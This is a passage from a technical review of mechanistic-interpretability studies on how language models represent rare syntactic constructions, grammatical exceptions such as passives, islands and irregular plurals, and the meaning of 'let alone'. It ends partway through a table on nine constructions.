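Topicalization is one of the rarest constructions but received little transfer, and restrictive relative clauses are the most common but sent little. The researchers attribute both exceptions to a lack of similarity with other constructions. They classified the constructions by the type of filler, the order of subject and verb, the kind of phrase that contains the clause, and whether the fronting is obligatory or serves the discourse. Constructions that matched on these properties generally showed more transfer. Pseudoclefts are as rare as topicalization, but they begin with "who" or "what", as questions do,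 and received a lot of transfer.

This explanation is plausible, but with four properties and a frequency count to draw on, many explanations could fit seven constructions. The classification also involves choices. Boguraev and colleagues say that only topicalization has a full phrase as its filler. In their templates, the cleft "It was the boy that the man liked" has "the boy" in the same position, but they classify the filler of a cleft as a silent element.

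The frequency pattern is also uncertain. With seven independent points, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and two of the points here are not independent because they share a single count. The figures for pseudoclefts and topicalization are based on six sentences each, from a treebank whose frequencies may differ from those in Pythia's training text. All the test sentences were English and built from templates.

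### A model trained on a child's share of text

*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) repeated part of this experiment on a small GPT-2 model trained on BabyLM. It used direct questions, which are common in speech to children, and topicalization, which is almost absent from it. The table shows the average effect, on the same log-odds measure, after 100 million tokens of training.

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
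|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The small model's representation was partly shared between questions and topicalization, but more transferred from topicalization to questions than the other way, which is the opposite of what the frequency account predicts. The direction learned from topicalization kept 80% of its effect when tested on questions, while the direction learned from questions kept only 59% when tested on topicalization. Transfer to topicalization was also poor in Pythia. Desai and Nair suggest that the model may develop a more specialized representation for questions because it encounters so many of them.

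It is not clear whether the difference lasts. The model continued training on the same text until it had processed a billion tokens. According to the main discussion, the two directions of transfer then had similar effects, but according to the caption of one graph, the difference persisted and grew slightly.

Desai and Nair also compared the model's progress with children's. Effects averaged about 3 after 10 million tokens, roughly the amount a child hears between the ages of two and five, and exceeded 8 only after about 50 million. Children show sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies at around 18 months. Desai and Nair conclude that models of language acquisition need built-in biases specific to language. But the GPT-2 model's slow progress could have other causes, because it learned only from text and lacked the speech, surroundings and social interaction that children have.

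### The attention heads involved

The direction that Boguraev and colleagues found lies in the residual stream, where different components could produce the same information. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) therefore looked at the components themselves. They used activation patching, an interchange intervention that replaces a component's whole activation. It doesn't learn a direction, so it can't overfit to training sentences.

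In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, three attention heads stood out for all seven constructions. Two are in layer 7 and one is in layer 9, counting from zero. They carry information from the filler to the last word before the gap. The same heads were important in 20 natural sentences with embedded questions. Larger Pythia models and two Gemma 3 models also used a small set of shared heads. The pattern was different in a control task about capital cities, where the related words were a similar distance apart.

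Kumon and Yanaka then multiplied the outputs of the three heads by factors of up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP. Accuracy improved on most filler-gap patterns where it was not already near its maximum, and also on binding, quantifiers and subject-verb agreement across an intervening phrase. These heads may therefore carry information about sentence structure in general. If so, rare filler-gap constructions and questions both rely on a mechanism that serves many kinds of grammar, rather than one specific to questions.

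Frequency did affect how quickly the mechanism developed. For questions after "know", the effects in the residual stream were close to their final values by step 4,000 of 143,000, while for pseudoclefts they were still lower at step 10,000. Kumon and Yanaka describe embedded questions as about 15 times as frequent as pseudoclefts, but the treebank counts give a ratio of 51 (15 is the ratio of embedded questions to clefts). The delay would be expected if a rare construction gradually adopts an existing mechanism, but a model could also need more time to encounter enough pseudoclefts.

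The same study raises doubts about DAS. Directions learned from one set of sentences failed on new vocabulary and new templates, while activation patching gave consistent results on both. Some of the weak transfer between constructions in the earlier experiments may therefore come from narrow training sentences. The evidence for the shared mechanism is stronger because activation patching also finds it. But the patching experiments only show that constructions use the same locations and can't identify which construction is the source, so claims about the source still depend on DAS.

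### Negative polarity items

Words such as "any" and "ever" are negative polarity items, which are grammatical only in certain contexts. For example, "No student has ever complained" is grammatical, but "The student has ever complained" is not. These contexts include negation, questions, conditionals, superlatives and phrases with "only". If a model had one mechanism for all these contexts, it could use what it learned from the common ones to handle the rare ones.

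In 1979 the linguist William Ladusaw proposed a property that could unite them. A context $f$ is downward entailing if a statement about a set implies the same statement about any smaller set inside it:

$$A \subseteq B \;\Rightarrow\; f(B) \text{ entails } f(A)$$

"No student ate vegetables" implies "No student ate carrots", so the context is downward entailing (a form of monotonicity) and allows "any". "The student ate vegetables" doesn't imply "The student ate carrots". Questions are a problem for the theory because they allow "any" without being downward entailing, and later linguists distinguished several types of context.

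Kumon and Yanaka describe a similar disagreement about language models. In 2021, Jumelet and colleagues used probes on a two-layer recurrent network, an older type of language model, and argued that it used monotonicity to handle all the contexts. In 2023, DeCarlo and colleagues examined the output probabilities of larger models and found that the models treated the contexts differently.

Kumon and Yanaka applied activation patching to eight contexts. They measured how the probability of "any" or "ever" changed between a suitable and an unsuitable context. They couldn't simply compare "any" with "some" here, because "some" is often acceptable whether or not "any" is.

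The important components differed across contexts. With "no", some information moved towards the end of the sentence in earlier layers than in other contexts. Conditionals and superlatives relied on different attention and feed-forward components at the last word. The researchers conclude that these models have no single shared mechanism for negative polarity items, perhaps because each context combines syntax and meaning differently.

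That result favours the varied account for the models they tested but doesn't refute the claim about the older network. Different heads could also detect monotonicity separately and write the answer along the same direction in the residual stream. One could test this by learning a direction from some contexts and applying it to others, as in the filler-gap experiments.

### Languages with more and less training text

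Boguraev and colleagues (2026) asked whether frequency plays a similar role across languages. If common constructions are sources and rare ones receivers, languages with a lot of training text might be sources for languages with little. They studied this in mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, and estimated how much training text it had in each language from the number of documents in a large web corpus. The table shows correlations across languages.

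| Correlation between | Number agreement | Gender agreement | Filler-gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of text and outgoing transfer | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Amount of text and incoming transfer | 0.25 | 0.77 | −0.06 |
| Outgoing and incoming transfer | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Similarity to the other languages and overall transfer | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The languages that sent the most transfer also tended to receive the most, and these were the languages most similar to the others. If the frequency account were right, languages with less text would receive more transfer, and the second row would be clearly negative. The correlations cover only 7 to 13 languages, so they are suggestive at best.

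There is better evidence that similarity matters. Across all four models, transfer was significantly weaker between languages whose syntax differed more, for all three phenomena and at every position tested. A language with little training text is not the same as a rare construction in a language with a lot of it, but Boguraev and colleagues also used similarity to explain the exceptions in English.

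### Shared units for agreement

The studies so far cover only a few kinds of grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared all 67 sentence patterns in BLiMP in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They adapted functional localization, a method from brain research that finds the regions whose responses differ most between two kinds of stimuli, such as faces and other objects.

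Their units are single coordinates of the residual stream. For each pattern, they compared the size of every unit's activation at the end of 1,000 grammatical and 1,000 ungrammatical sentences, and kept the 1% of units with the clearest difference. Two random selections of this size would share about 1% of their units.

The selections were consistent, with 63% to 95% of the selected units the same when the researchers split a pattern's sentences into two halves. Setting the selected activations to zero lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average drop ranged from 0.8 points in the DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma, so the evidence that models use these units is much stronger for some models than for others.

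Different kinds of agreement shared many units:

| Patterns compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these books"), among themselves | 68.9% |
| Subject and verb, among themselves | 40.3% |
| Words like "herself" and their antecedents, among themselves | 23.1% |
| One kind of agreement with another | 15.3–23.2% |
| Agreement with other phenomena | 5.7–8.2% |

Some of the units shared between kinds of agreement may respond to differences in wording as well as to agreement. As a control, the researchers replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, not far below the 15.3% overlap between kinds of agreement.

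The pattern partly extended to other languages. In Gemma, agreement units for English overlapped by 10% with those for Russian and by 2.2% with those for Chinese. Among 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

By contrast, patterns involving ellipsis or argument structure shared only slightly more units with one another than with unrelated patterns. Those involving quantifiers or irregular forms shared almost no units even within their own category, although each had a consistent set of units. No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 patterns in any model. Kryvosheieva and colleagues take this as evidence against general-purpose syntax units.

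Low overlap between units doesn't rule out a shared direction, because a direction can be spread thinly over many coordinates. The three attention heads in Pythia, which affected several areas of BLiMP, are also a different kind of component from these coordinates. BLiMP contains neither the AANN nor "let alone", so the study doesn't show whether those constructions share units with related ones. The result for irregular forms is easier to interpret, because a model choosing between "broke" and "broken" needs information about that particular verb, which it can't get from what it has learned about regular verbs.

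## How do models represent exceptions to a grammatical rule?

How models represent exceptions seems to depend on the rule. For irregular plurals such as "men", models store a fact about each word but process irregular and regular plurals partly through the same latents. For questions such as "I know what she baked cookies and won", which break a rule about "and", models seem to weaken their ordinary mechanism for questions by varying amounts. For verbs without a passive, such as "last", researchers have studied only training text and behaviour, so nobody knows how models represent the exception.

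### Three ways to store an exception

A model could store exceptions as a list of words. The vectors for "last" and "cost" would separately encode that the verb has no passive.

A model could also represent exceptions through a graded property that several words share. For example, verbs differ in how much the subject affects the object, and a model could make the passive less probable when that effect is weaker.

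A third possibility is a general mechanism that the context can block. The model would then process an exception with the same components as an ordinary sentence, but something else in the sentence would reduce their influence on the output. The three possibilities predict different things inside the model:

| | Word list | Graded property | Blocked mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new word | Follows the rule until the model has evidence about that word | Gets its status from its meaning or use | Is an exception wherever the context triggers the block |
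| Changing the activation | Changing the entry for one word leaves other exceptions alone | One direction changes the acceptability of all the words | Removing the block restores the ordinary mechanism |

A model could also combine them. Suppose the ordinary mechanism raises the log odds of some continuation by $m$, and an exception leaves only

$$(1 - b)\,m$$

where $b$ is the strength of the block. With $m = 6$ and $b = 0.5$, an effect of 3 remains. The model could look up $b$ for each word, as in a list, or calculate it from a property that many words share. Evidence of a block therefore doesn't show what controls it. Graded acceptability doesn't rule out a list either, because a list can contain intermediate values. Better evidence against a list would be a direction learned from some exceptions that also works on others.

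### Verbs without a passive

English speakers reject "An hour was lasted by the meeting" but accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", though most have probably never heard either verb in the passive. Learners must somehow tell impossible combinations from merely rare ones, a problem linguists call Baker's paradox. Innate constraints probably don't fully explain how they do it, because the exceptions differ between languages. Kinyarwanda, for example, allows the equivalent of "Two buttons are had by the shirt".

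*Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules* (Leong and Linzen, 2023) compared people and models on 18 verbs that linguists had described as lacking a passive, plus 10 ordinary verbs. The 18 verbs formed five groups of verbs with similar meanings. For instance, "last", "take" and "require" all fit "The journey ___ three days".

Participants rated active and passive sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. A verb's passive drop is its average active rating minus its average passive rating. The drop was 59.4 points for the group that includes "last" but 8.0 for verbs like "emit", which did not differ significantly from verbs like "push". Verbs within the same group also differed. "Last" had a much larger drop than "take" or "require", and "resemble" had a larger one than "match" or "mirror", so broad similarity of meaning can't explain all the exceptions.

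For a model, the passive drop compares average log probabilities per token:

$$\text{drop} = \frac{\log p(\text{active})}{n_{\text{active}}} - \frac{\log p(\text{passive})}{n_{\text{passive}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens. Dividing by $n$ adjusts for the two extra words in the passive versions. If an active sentence of 6 tokens has a log probability of −30 and its passive of 8 tokens has −56, the averages are −5 and −7, and the drop is 2.

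The researchers trained five GPT-2 models on 100 million words of web text. The models' average drops had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human ones, and "last", "cost" and "resemble" stood out in their groups for both models and people. The four original GPT-2 models, trained on about 8 billion words, matched people less well, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.66. Models can therefore learn much of the pattern from about as many words as a child encounters.

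One explanation is entrenchment. A learner who often encounters a verb in the active and never in the passive may conclude that the passive is impossible. In the models' training text, verbs with relatively few passives tended to have larger drops. But the relationship was weak, and it couldn't explain how bad the passive was for some verbs.

Frequency is also hard to separate from meaning. Verbs whose subjects don't affect their objects are rare in the passive, so either fact could teach a learner the exception. Leong and Linzen (2024), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, separated the two by changing what models read:

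- To test frequency, they made an ordinary verb much rarer in the passive.
- To test meaning, they gave a verb without a passive the kinds of subjects and objects that typically occur with a verb that has one.
- To test both together, they added an invented verb that occurred only in the active, and varied how often it occurred and in what kinds of context.

Frequency and meaning each had an effect, and there was no evidence that the effect of one depended on the other. Neither could account for the full difference between verbs with and without a passive, so the text must contain other evidence too. A model trained on unaltered text had a correlation of 0.9 with human ratings, higher than simpler models based on frequency. (This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.71, which measures only agreement in rank.)

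The effect of frequency would fit a model that stores each verb separately, while the effect of meaning suggests that the verbs share a property. But Leong and Linzen measured only the probabilities of sentences, which can't show how a model stores the exceptions. One could test this directly by learning a direction from sentences with "last" and "cost", then checking whether changing an activation along it also makes the passive of "resemble" more probable.

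The human ratings are also less clearly graded than they look when averaged. Nearly everyone rated "Seventeen minutes was lasted by her speech" close to 0. When "took" replaced "lasted", the ratings covered the whole scale, but with "required" they formed two clusters. A middling average can mean that people disagree rather than that each of them finds the sentence half acceptable. A model that learns from many writers could assign an intermediate probability in either case.

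### Questions that break a rule about "and"

In 1967 the linguist John Robert Ross proposed that a question word can't link to a gap in only one half of a phrase joined by "and". This rule explains why "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. Linguists call a phrase that blocks such links an island. But people readily accept "I know what she looked down and saw", which has the same structure.

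In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) investigated how models handle this difference. They used 46 pairs of verb phrases from a study by Fergus and colleagues, in which 442 people rated questions such as "What did she bake cookies and win?" from 1 to 7. They turned the questions into statements like "I know what she baked cookies and won" and dropped the unsuitable ones, leaving 33 templates. They assumed that the original ratings also apply to the statements.

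The test compares two possible next words, a full stop (which leaves a gap) and a word such as "it" (which fills it). It measures the surprisal $S$ of each after "what" and after "that":

$$\big[S(\text{it} \mid \text{what}) - S(\text{it} \mid \text{that})\big] - \big[S(\text{.} \mid \text{what}) - S(\text{.} \mid \text{that})\big]$$

Suppose that after "looked down and saw", "it" has a surprisal of 9 bits if the sentence began with "I know what" and 4 bits if it began with "I know that". For the full stop, the values are 3 and 7 bits. The score is $5 - (-4) = 9$. A high score means the model connects "what" with the gap, while a score near 0 means "what" makes almost no difference.

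Across 25 models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters, the scores' correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. The table shows some of the phrases the researchers used in later experiments. They chose them partly because the model scores and human ratings agreed, so the match in the table is closer than usual.

| Verb phrases | Human rating | GPT-2 | Pythia 410M | Qwen2 0.5B |
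|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 5.68 | 4.90 |
| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 3.13 | 4.66 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| baked cookies and won | 2.16 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| ate candy and developed | 2.11 | −0.76 | 0.19 | 1.34 |

### Is the ordinary mechanism blocked?

Boguraev and Mahowald then used DAS on the three models in the table. They learned directions from ordinary questions, such as "I saw what she got", and tested those directions on questions with "and". Like the filler-gap experiments on rare constructions, this experiment tests whether two sentence types share a mechanism. They looked for directions in the output of each layer, in the attention heads and in the feed-forward networks.

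The directions had large effects on phrases with high scores, such as "went back and got", and smaller effects on phrases with low scores. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that models process the acceptable questions with their ordinary filler-gap mechanism and that the other phrases block this mechanism to varying degrees.

The conclusion about acceptable questions is well supported, because the directions came from sentences without "and". The small effects on unacceptable questions are harder to interpret, because the effect measure compares the same four probabilities as the score above. If an intervention replaced the model's entire state after "that" with its state after "what", the effect would equal the score, apart from the unit. When the score is near 0, there is therefore little to transfer, whether the mechanism starts and is then blocked or never starts.

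To test the block more directly, the researchers took eight clearly acceptable and eight clearly unacceptable pairs of verb phrases. They used DAS to find a direction that would make an unacceptable sentence behave like an acceptable one. For example, they took the value along this direction from "I saw what she looked down and saw" and put it into "I saw what she baked cookies and won", which should make a full stop more probable. Each run trained on six pairs of each kind and tested on the other two.

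The interventions also worked on the phrases left out of training, which would not be expected if the model stored a separate entry for each phrase. Across all 33 templates, each phrase's average position along the direction correlated strongly with its score, so intermediate phrases tended to lie between the two extremes. Positions correlated even more strongly with the human ratings at most points in the sentence. However, 16 of the 33 templates are the extreme phrases, which alone could produce much of the correlation.

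In GPT-2 the effect was strong from the words after the first verb onwards, but in Pythia and Qwen2 it was weak until the second verb, the last word before the gap. Evidence from the second verb is less informative, because a direction that only represented how probable a full stop is would also separate the phrases and change the prediction. The evidence for a separate signal that controls the block therefore comes mainly from GPT-2.

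### What controls the block?

The signal may be much simpler than a judgement about whether the question is acceptable. Boguraev and Mahowald trained a classifier on GloVe vectors, which do not depend on context, and tested it on each of 16 phrases after training on the other 15. It classified 75% of the phrases correctly using only the first verb, and all 16 using the average vector of the whole first verb phrase.

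In this set, the first verb has an object in all the unacceptable phrases ("baked cookies", "picked strawberries") and in none of the acceptable ones ("looked down", "went home"). The learned direction might therefore represent whether the first verb has an object, which Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge they can't rule out. Sentences that don't follow this pattern would help test that explanation. For example, "I know who she picked up the phone and called" has an object in the first phrase but sounds fairly natural, while "I know what she slept and painted" has none and sounds bad.

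To find out what else the direction might represent, the researchers ran GPT-2 on 100,000 random chunks of text from Project Gutenberg, a collection of old books. Each chunk was eight tokens long, like the test sentences. They measured each chunk's position along the direction learned at "and" in a middle layer, then read the chunks at the two extremes.

"And" often joined actions in a sequence near the acceptable end, as in "crept up and stolen", and mostly joined things near the unacceptable end, as in "books and papers". Other words followed the same pattern, with "to" in "sat down to make" near the acceptable end and "or" and "nor" near the unacceptable end. Boguraev and Mahowald propose two kinds of "and", one that relates events and one that only adds items together.

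Ross suggested that "went to the store and bought" comes from "went to the store to buy", so its "and" isn't a real conjunction. Later linguists rejected that analysis. In 2002 Andrew Kehler argued that the link to a gap is possible when the events joined by "and" form a sequence or one causes the other, but not when they are merely parallel. Boguraev and Mahowald, unlike Ross, treat the difference as a matter of degree.

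But the chunks also fit a more superficial explanation. In seven of the eight acceptable training phrases, the word just before "and" is a short adverb such as "down", "up" or "back". In all the unacceptable ones, an object comes before "and". The chunks nearest the acceptable end include "back and forth", "in and out" and "up and down", which don't join two events. Several of the examples with "to" also follow "down" or "up". GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its activation at "and" can't depend on the second verb, and the direction can only reflect what came before. The idea that there are two kinds of "and" is therefore still a hypothesis, which the researchers suggest testing on people, rather than a finding about English or GPT-2.

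The island results fit a general mechanism with a graded block better than they fit the other two ways to store an exception. These results come from small models and English sentences, and it is still uncertain which property controls the block.

### How irregular plurals develop during training

An irregular plural such as "men" doesn't follow the usual English rule for forming plurals, but it does follow the normal rule for subject-verb agreement, as in "the men are". A model therefore has to learn that "men" is plural, and it could then handle agreement with the same mechanism it uses for "dogs".

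Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied how the representations behind agreement develop. Separate SAEs trained on different stages of a model have unrelated dictionaries, which makes it difficult to match their latents. A crosscoder solves this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different points in training. If $x_c$ is the activation at checkpoint $c$, then

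$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\, x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^{c}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}^{c}$$

The latent values $f$ are the same for all checkpoints, but each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder weights. A latent can therefore contribute a lot to the activation at one checkpoint and nothing at another. The training loss is the ordinary SAE loss summed over the checkpoints.

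To find out when a latent matters for agreement, the researchers estimated its indirect effect (IE). This is how much setting the latent to zero shifts the log probabilities from the correct verb towards the wrong one. They then compared two checkpoints:

$$\text{relative effect} = \frac{|\text{IE}_2|}{|\text{IE}_1| + |\text{IE}_2|}$$

If a latent has an effect of 0.2 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.6 at the later one, the relative effect is 0.75. Values near 0 mean the latent matters mainly at the earlier checkpoint, and values near 1 mean it matters mainly at the later one.

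The billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy on agreement rose from chance to over 90% between the checkpoints at 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training text. The table lists some of the most influential latents from the middle layer.

| Checkpoints compared | What activates the latent | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|
| 128 million and 1 billion tokens | "people" | 0.53 |
| 128 million and 1 billion tokens | "men" | 0.56 |
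| 1 billion and 4 billion tokens | Regular plurals for groups of people | 0.00 |
| 1 billion and 4 billion tokens | Regular plurals | 0.88 |
| 4 billion and 286 billion tokens | Regular and irregular plurals | 0.19 |
| 4 billion and 286 billion tokens | Regular and irregular plurals for groups of people | 0.37 |

Early in training, individual irregular plurals had their own latents, but later, regular and irregular plurals shared some latents. Bayazit and colleagues describe a general shift from detecting specific words to detecting more abstract grammatical categories, and found a similar shift in OLMo, another open model.

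These results do not show that a rule simply replaced a list. Each pair of checkpoints in the table has its own crosscoder, so nobody can follow the latent for "men" to see whether it merged with another. A latent for regular plurals already mattered at 1 billion tokens, and some word-specific latents remained important at 286 billion. In a crosscoder for three checkpoints, latents for the singular words "man" and "woman" had a substantial share of their effect at that later point. The researchers also examined only the ten most influential latents at each checkpoint, and a latent that drops off that list may still exist.

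The researchers wrote their own descriptions of the latents, based on the texts that activated each one most strongly. This method can miss weaker activations on unrelated words. They also estimated the latents' effects from gradients and checked the estimates by removing latents one at a time. For Pythia, the estimated relative effects had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the results of removal, so the estimates are fairly reliable.

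### Plural as the marked form

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, traced number from the subject to the verb in a fully trained model. They trained SAEs on the components of the six-layer Pythia-70M, then swapped the value of one latent at a time between paired sentence beginnings such as "The man in the park" and "The men in the park". They measured the effect on 367 pairs of verb forms because a single pair like "is" and "are" might not separate number from other differences, such as tense.

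In most sentence types, the latents that influenced the verb were active on plural nouns and only weakly active on singular ones. The researchers found latents for singular nouns only in their longest sentences. They conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. One latent near the output makes singular verbs more probable by default, and plural subjects suppress it. This is another general mechanism that can be blocked, although here the blocking is part of the ordinary grammar.

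They repeated part of the analysis on the input vectors of two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the strongest latent in each model for sentences like "The man in the park". Each percentage is the share of the difference between the singular and plural sentences that came from swapping that latent alone.

| Model | Making a plural subject singular | Making a singular subject plural |
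|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 63% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 47% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 67% |

In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural mark had a larger effect than adding it, but in Llama, adding it had the larger effect. In all three models, nearly all the influential latents are active on plurals.

The SAEs themselves might contribute to this pattern. Latents that are zero add nothing to the sparsity penalty, and an SAE can absorb a common value, such as singular number, into its constant term. However, Yao and colleagues found their agreement circuit without SAEs, and its subject neurons also respond mainly to plurals.

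In Pythia-70M, irregular plurals share latents with regular ones, and these latents divide plurals by meaning. One latent is especially active on nouns for people, including "men", "women" and "children" as well as "teachers" and "farmers". Another is active mostly on nouns for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks".

The way these models split text into tokens helps explain this. Pythia has one token for "go" and another for "goes", rather than splitting "goes" into "go" and "-s", and the same is true of many common nouns and their plurals. At the input, "dogs" is no more similar to "dog" than "men" is to "man", so the model has to learn separately that each of these plural tokens is plural. In this sense it has a list of both regular and irregular plurals, and each entry activates latents that many nouns share. This account fits the evidence better than one in which the model stores irregular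 plurals separately.

A noun such as "deer" can't work in quite this way, because its singular and plural are the same token. Its input vector is the same in "one deer" and "two deer", and so is the output of Pythia's first feed-forward network, which receives no information from other words. Attention has to bring in the number from "one" or "two". Solinsky and Pakhomov use "deer" to illustrate why a model might need another representation, but their sentence pairs differ only in the form of the subject, so a pair with "deer" would be two identical sentences. One could test such nouns by comparing "The two deer in the park" with "The one deer in the park" and checking whether the later plural latents are the same ones that "dogs" activates.

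## Do the features carry a construction's meaning or only its form?

Most of the features researchers have found track a construction's form. Some larger models also draw the right conclusions from "let alone" and similar constructions, but there is little evidence about where in the network they represent that meaning. The best causal evidence is about idioms, whose meanings a model can store with particular words.

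A construction pairs a form with a meaning, so a feature that tracks only the form misses the meaning. If a latent were active on every "let alone" and helped the model predict the surrounding words, it would look like a let-alone feature even if the model never inferred that the second item ranks above the first. A model can recognize a construction's form without using its meaning. For example, BERT's activations distinguished comparative correlatives from lookalikes, but BERT failed to draw inferences from the correlatives.

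### "Let alone" in small models

Scivetti and colleagues (2025) tested language models on both the form and the meaning of "let alone". The models had 97 million parameters and were trained on the 100 million words of BabyLM. The tests of form covered the restrictions on negation, full clauses and clefts.

In the test of meaning, a model reads "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses let alone the black sunglasses." It should then prefer "The black sunglasses are more expensive than the red sunglasses" to the same sentence with the colours swapped. This preference must be stronger than when "and" replaces "let alone", because "and" doesn't imply that either pair costs more. Each item also has a version with the colours reversed in the first sentence, and the model must get both versions right, so guessing would score 25%.

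The researchers then retrained the models on text from which they had removed more and more of the relevant evidence. All scores are percentages.

| Removed from the training text | Sentences removed | Needs a negation | No full clauses | No clefts | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 98.6 | 88.1 | 96.5 | 4.9 |
| "Let alone", "much less", "never mind", "not to mention" | 2,312 | 91.9 | 97.6 | 93.7 | 9.3 |
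| Those four, plus "more than" and "less than" | about 70,000 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 11.2 |
| Every "let" | about 165,000 | 71.8 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Every "alone" | about 16,000 | 85.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Every "let" and every "alone" | about 180,000 | 62.9 | 0.0 | 7.7 | 6.4 |

The models learned the restrictions on form almost perfectly, even without any examples of "let alone" or its relatives. This agrees with the finding that models can learn the AANN without direct examples. But the models still learned something from examples about what "let alone" allows. "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone you the red crate" is grammatical, so models should score about 25% on a test that treats it as an error. They scored 37.5% when trained on the full text and 58.1% when trained without the four constructions, so removing the examples made them more likely to reject grammatical sentences.

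Scivetti and colleagues conclude from the last three rows that the models build on what they learned about "let" and "alone" in other contexts. A simpler explanation is that a model can't properly process a word it never encountered in training. In the last row, a model that had never encountered either word still scored 62.9% on the negation test, so the test is partly solvable without any knowledge of the construction. The researchers suspect that "and" is itself slightly less likely after a negation, where English often uses "or".

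The meaning scores are far below chance, so they don't look like random guessing. If "let alone" made a model slightly favour one colour regardless of order, the model would get exactly one version of every item right and score 0%. It would also score 0% if it favoured follow-ups that mention things in their original order. The preferences were tiny. GPT-4.1 scored 94% on the same items, so they are solvable, but it was prompted to consider the meaning of "let alone" and then identify which sentence was true.

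### Larger models and clearer scales

Scivetti and colleagues (2026) argue that the sunglasses are a poor test because red and black don't suggest a scale of price. A model might learn that "let alone" ranks two things and still fail to identify the scale. They wrote new items with adjectives that form a natural scale, such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one." The follow-up is "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one", or the same sentence with "harder".

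A model could choose "easier" here just because tiny rocks are light, so the test again subtracts a control, this time with "or". An item counts as correct if

$$\big[S(\text{harder}) - S(\text{easier})\big]_{\text{let alone}} > \big[S(\text{harder}) - S(\text{easier})\big]_{\text{or}}$$

where $S$ is the surprisal of the follow-up sentence with that word. Suppose that "harder" has 9 bits and "easier" 5 bits after "let alone", and 8 and 6 bits after "or". The differences are 4 and 2, so "let alone" has moved the model towards the right conclusion. Chance is 50%.

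The study covered "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind" in 36 models. The table shows average scores for some of the causal models, along with a separate test of form. Chance is 50% on both.

| Model | Training text (tokens) | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 180 billion | 98.4% | 50.9% |
| Pythia 70M | 260 billion | 95.7% | 51.1% |
| Pythia 410M | 260 billion | 99.4% | 52.0% |
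| Pythia 2.8B | 260 billion | 96.4% | 86.7% |
| Pythia 12B | 260 billion | 96.3% | 96.5% |
| Ettin 400M | 2 trillion | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | 96.0% | 60.6% |

The two studies therefore agree about small models. OPT 125M is nearly the same size and design as the 2025 models. It was trained on about 1,800 times as much text and tested on clearer items, but it still scored at chance on meaning. The 2026 study also reports that models trained on only as much text as a child encounters fail, but none of the 36 models in its tables was trained on so little. BERT had the least training text, about 3 billion tokens.

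Model size explains much of the difference between the studies. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text, where "let alone" occurs about 2,900 times per billion tokens, or roughly 750,000 times in total. That was enough for the largest model but not for the smallest. When the researchers considered size, amount of training text and architecture together, only size had a significant effect.

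But size isn't the whole explanation. Ettin 400M did much better than Pythia 410M, which is about the same size, and this suggests that Ettin's additional or different training text helped. Yet OLMo 2 7B did poorly, even though it is much larger than Ettin and was trained on twice as much text. It's also unclear how much the new test items contributed, because the researchers didn't run the 36 models on the old ones.

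The best evidence that a model uses the construction itself comes from sentences that contradict common sense. "I couldn't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one" implies that the tiny rock is harder to lift. In Pythia 12B, "let alone" moved the predictions towards the implied conclusion even when it was implausible, although the model did somewhat better on sensible sentences. Two smaller Ettin models relied more on plausibility. Early in training, their scores sometimes rose sharply on sensible sentences without improving on the odd ones.

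Pythia 12B learned the form much earlier in training than the meaning. Between checkpoints, gains in meaning barely correlated with gains in form, but correlated moderately (0.48) with gains on a test of physical relations between objects. A model may need to learn what makes things hard to lift or reach before it can interpret "let alone". The correlation doesn't establish this, since both abilities could depend on something else that improves at the same time.

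### Nine constructions

"Let alone" might be unusually difficult, so it helps to compare it with other constructions. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tested nine constructions with about 43,000 pairs of short texts. Both texts in a pair begin with the same construction, but one ends with a correct conclusion and the other with an incorrect one. The model should give the correct one a higher probability. The table shows how often at least two of three English speakers chose the correct conclusion, and how the Pythia models' scores changed with size.

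| Construction | Example | Correct conclusion | People | Larger Pythia models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let-alone | He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma | Helping Emma is more difficult | 97% | Improve only at large sizes |
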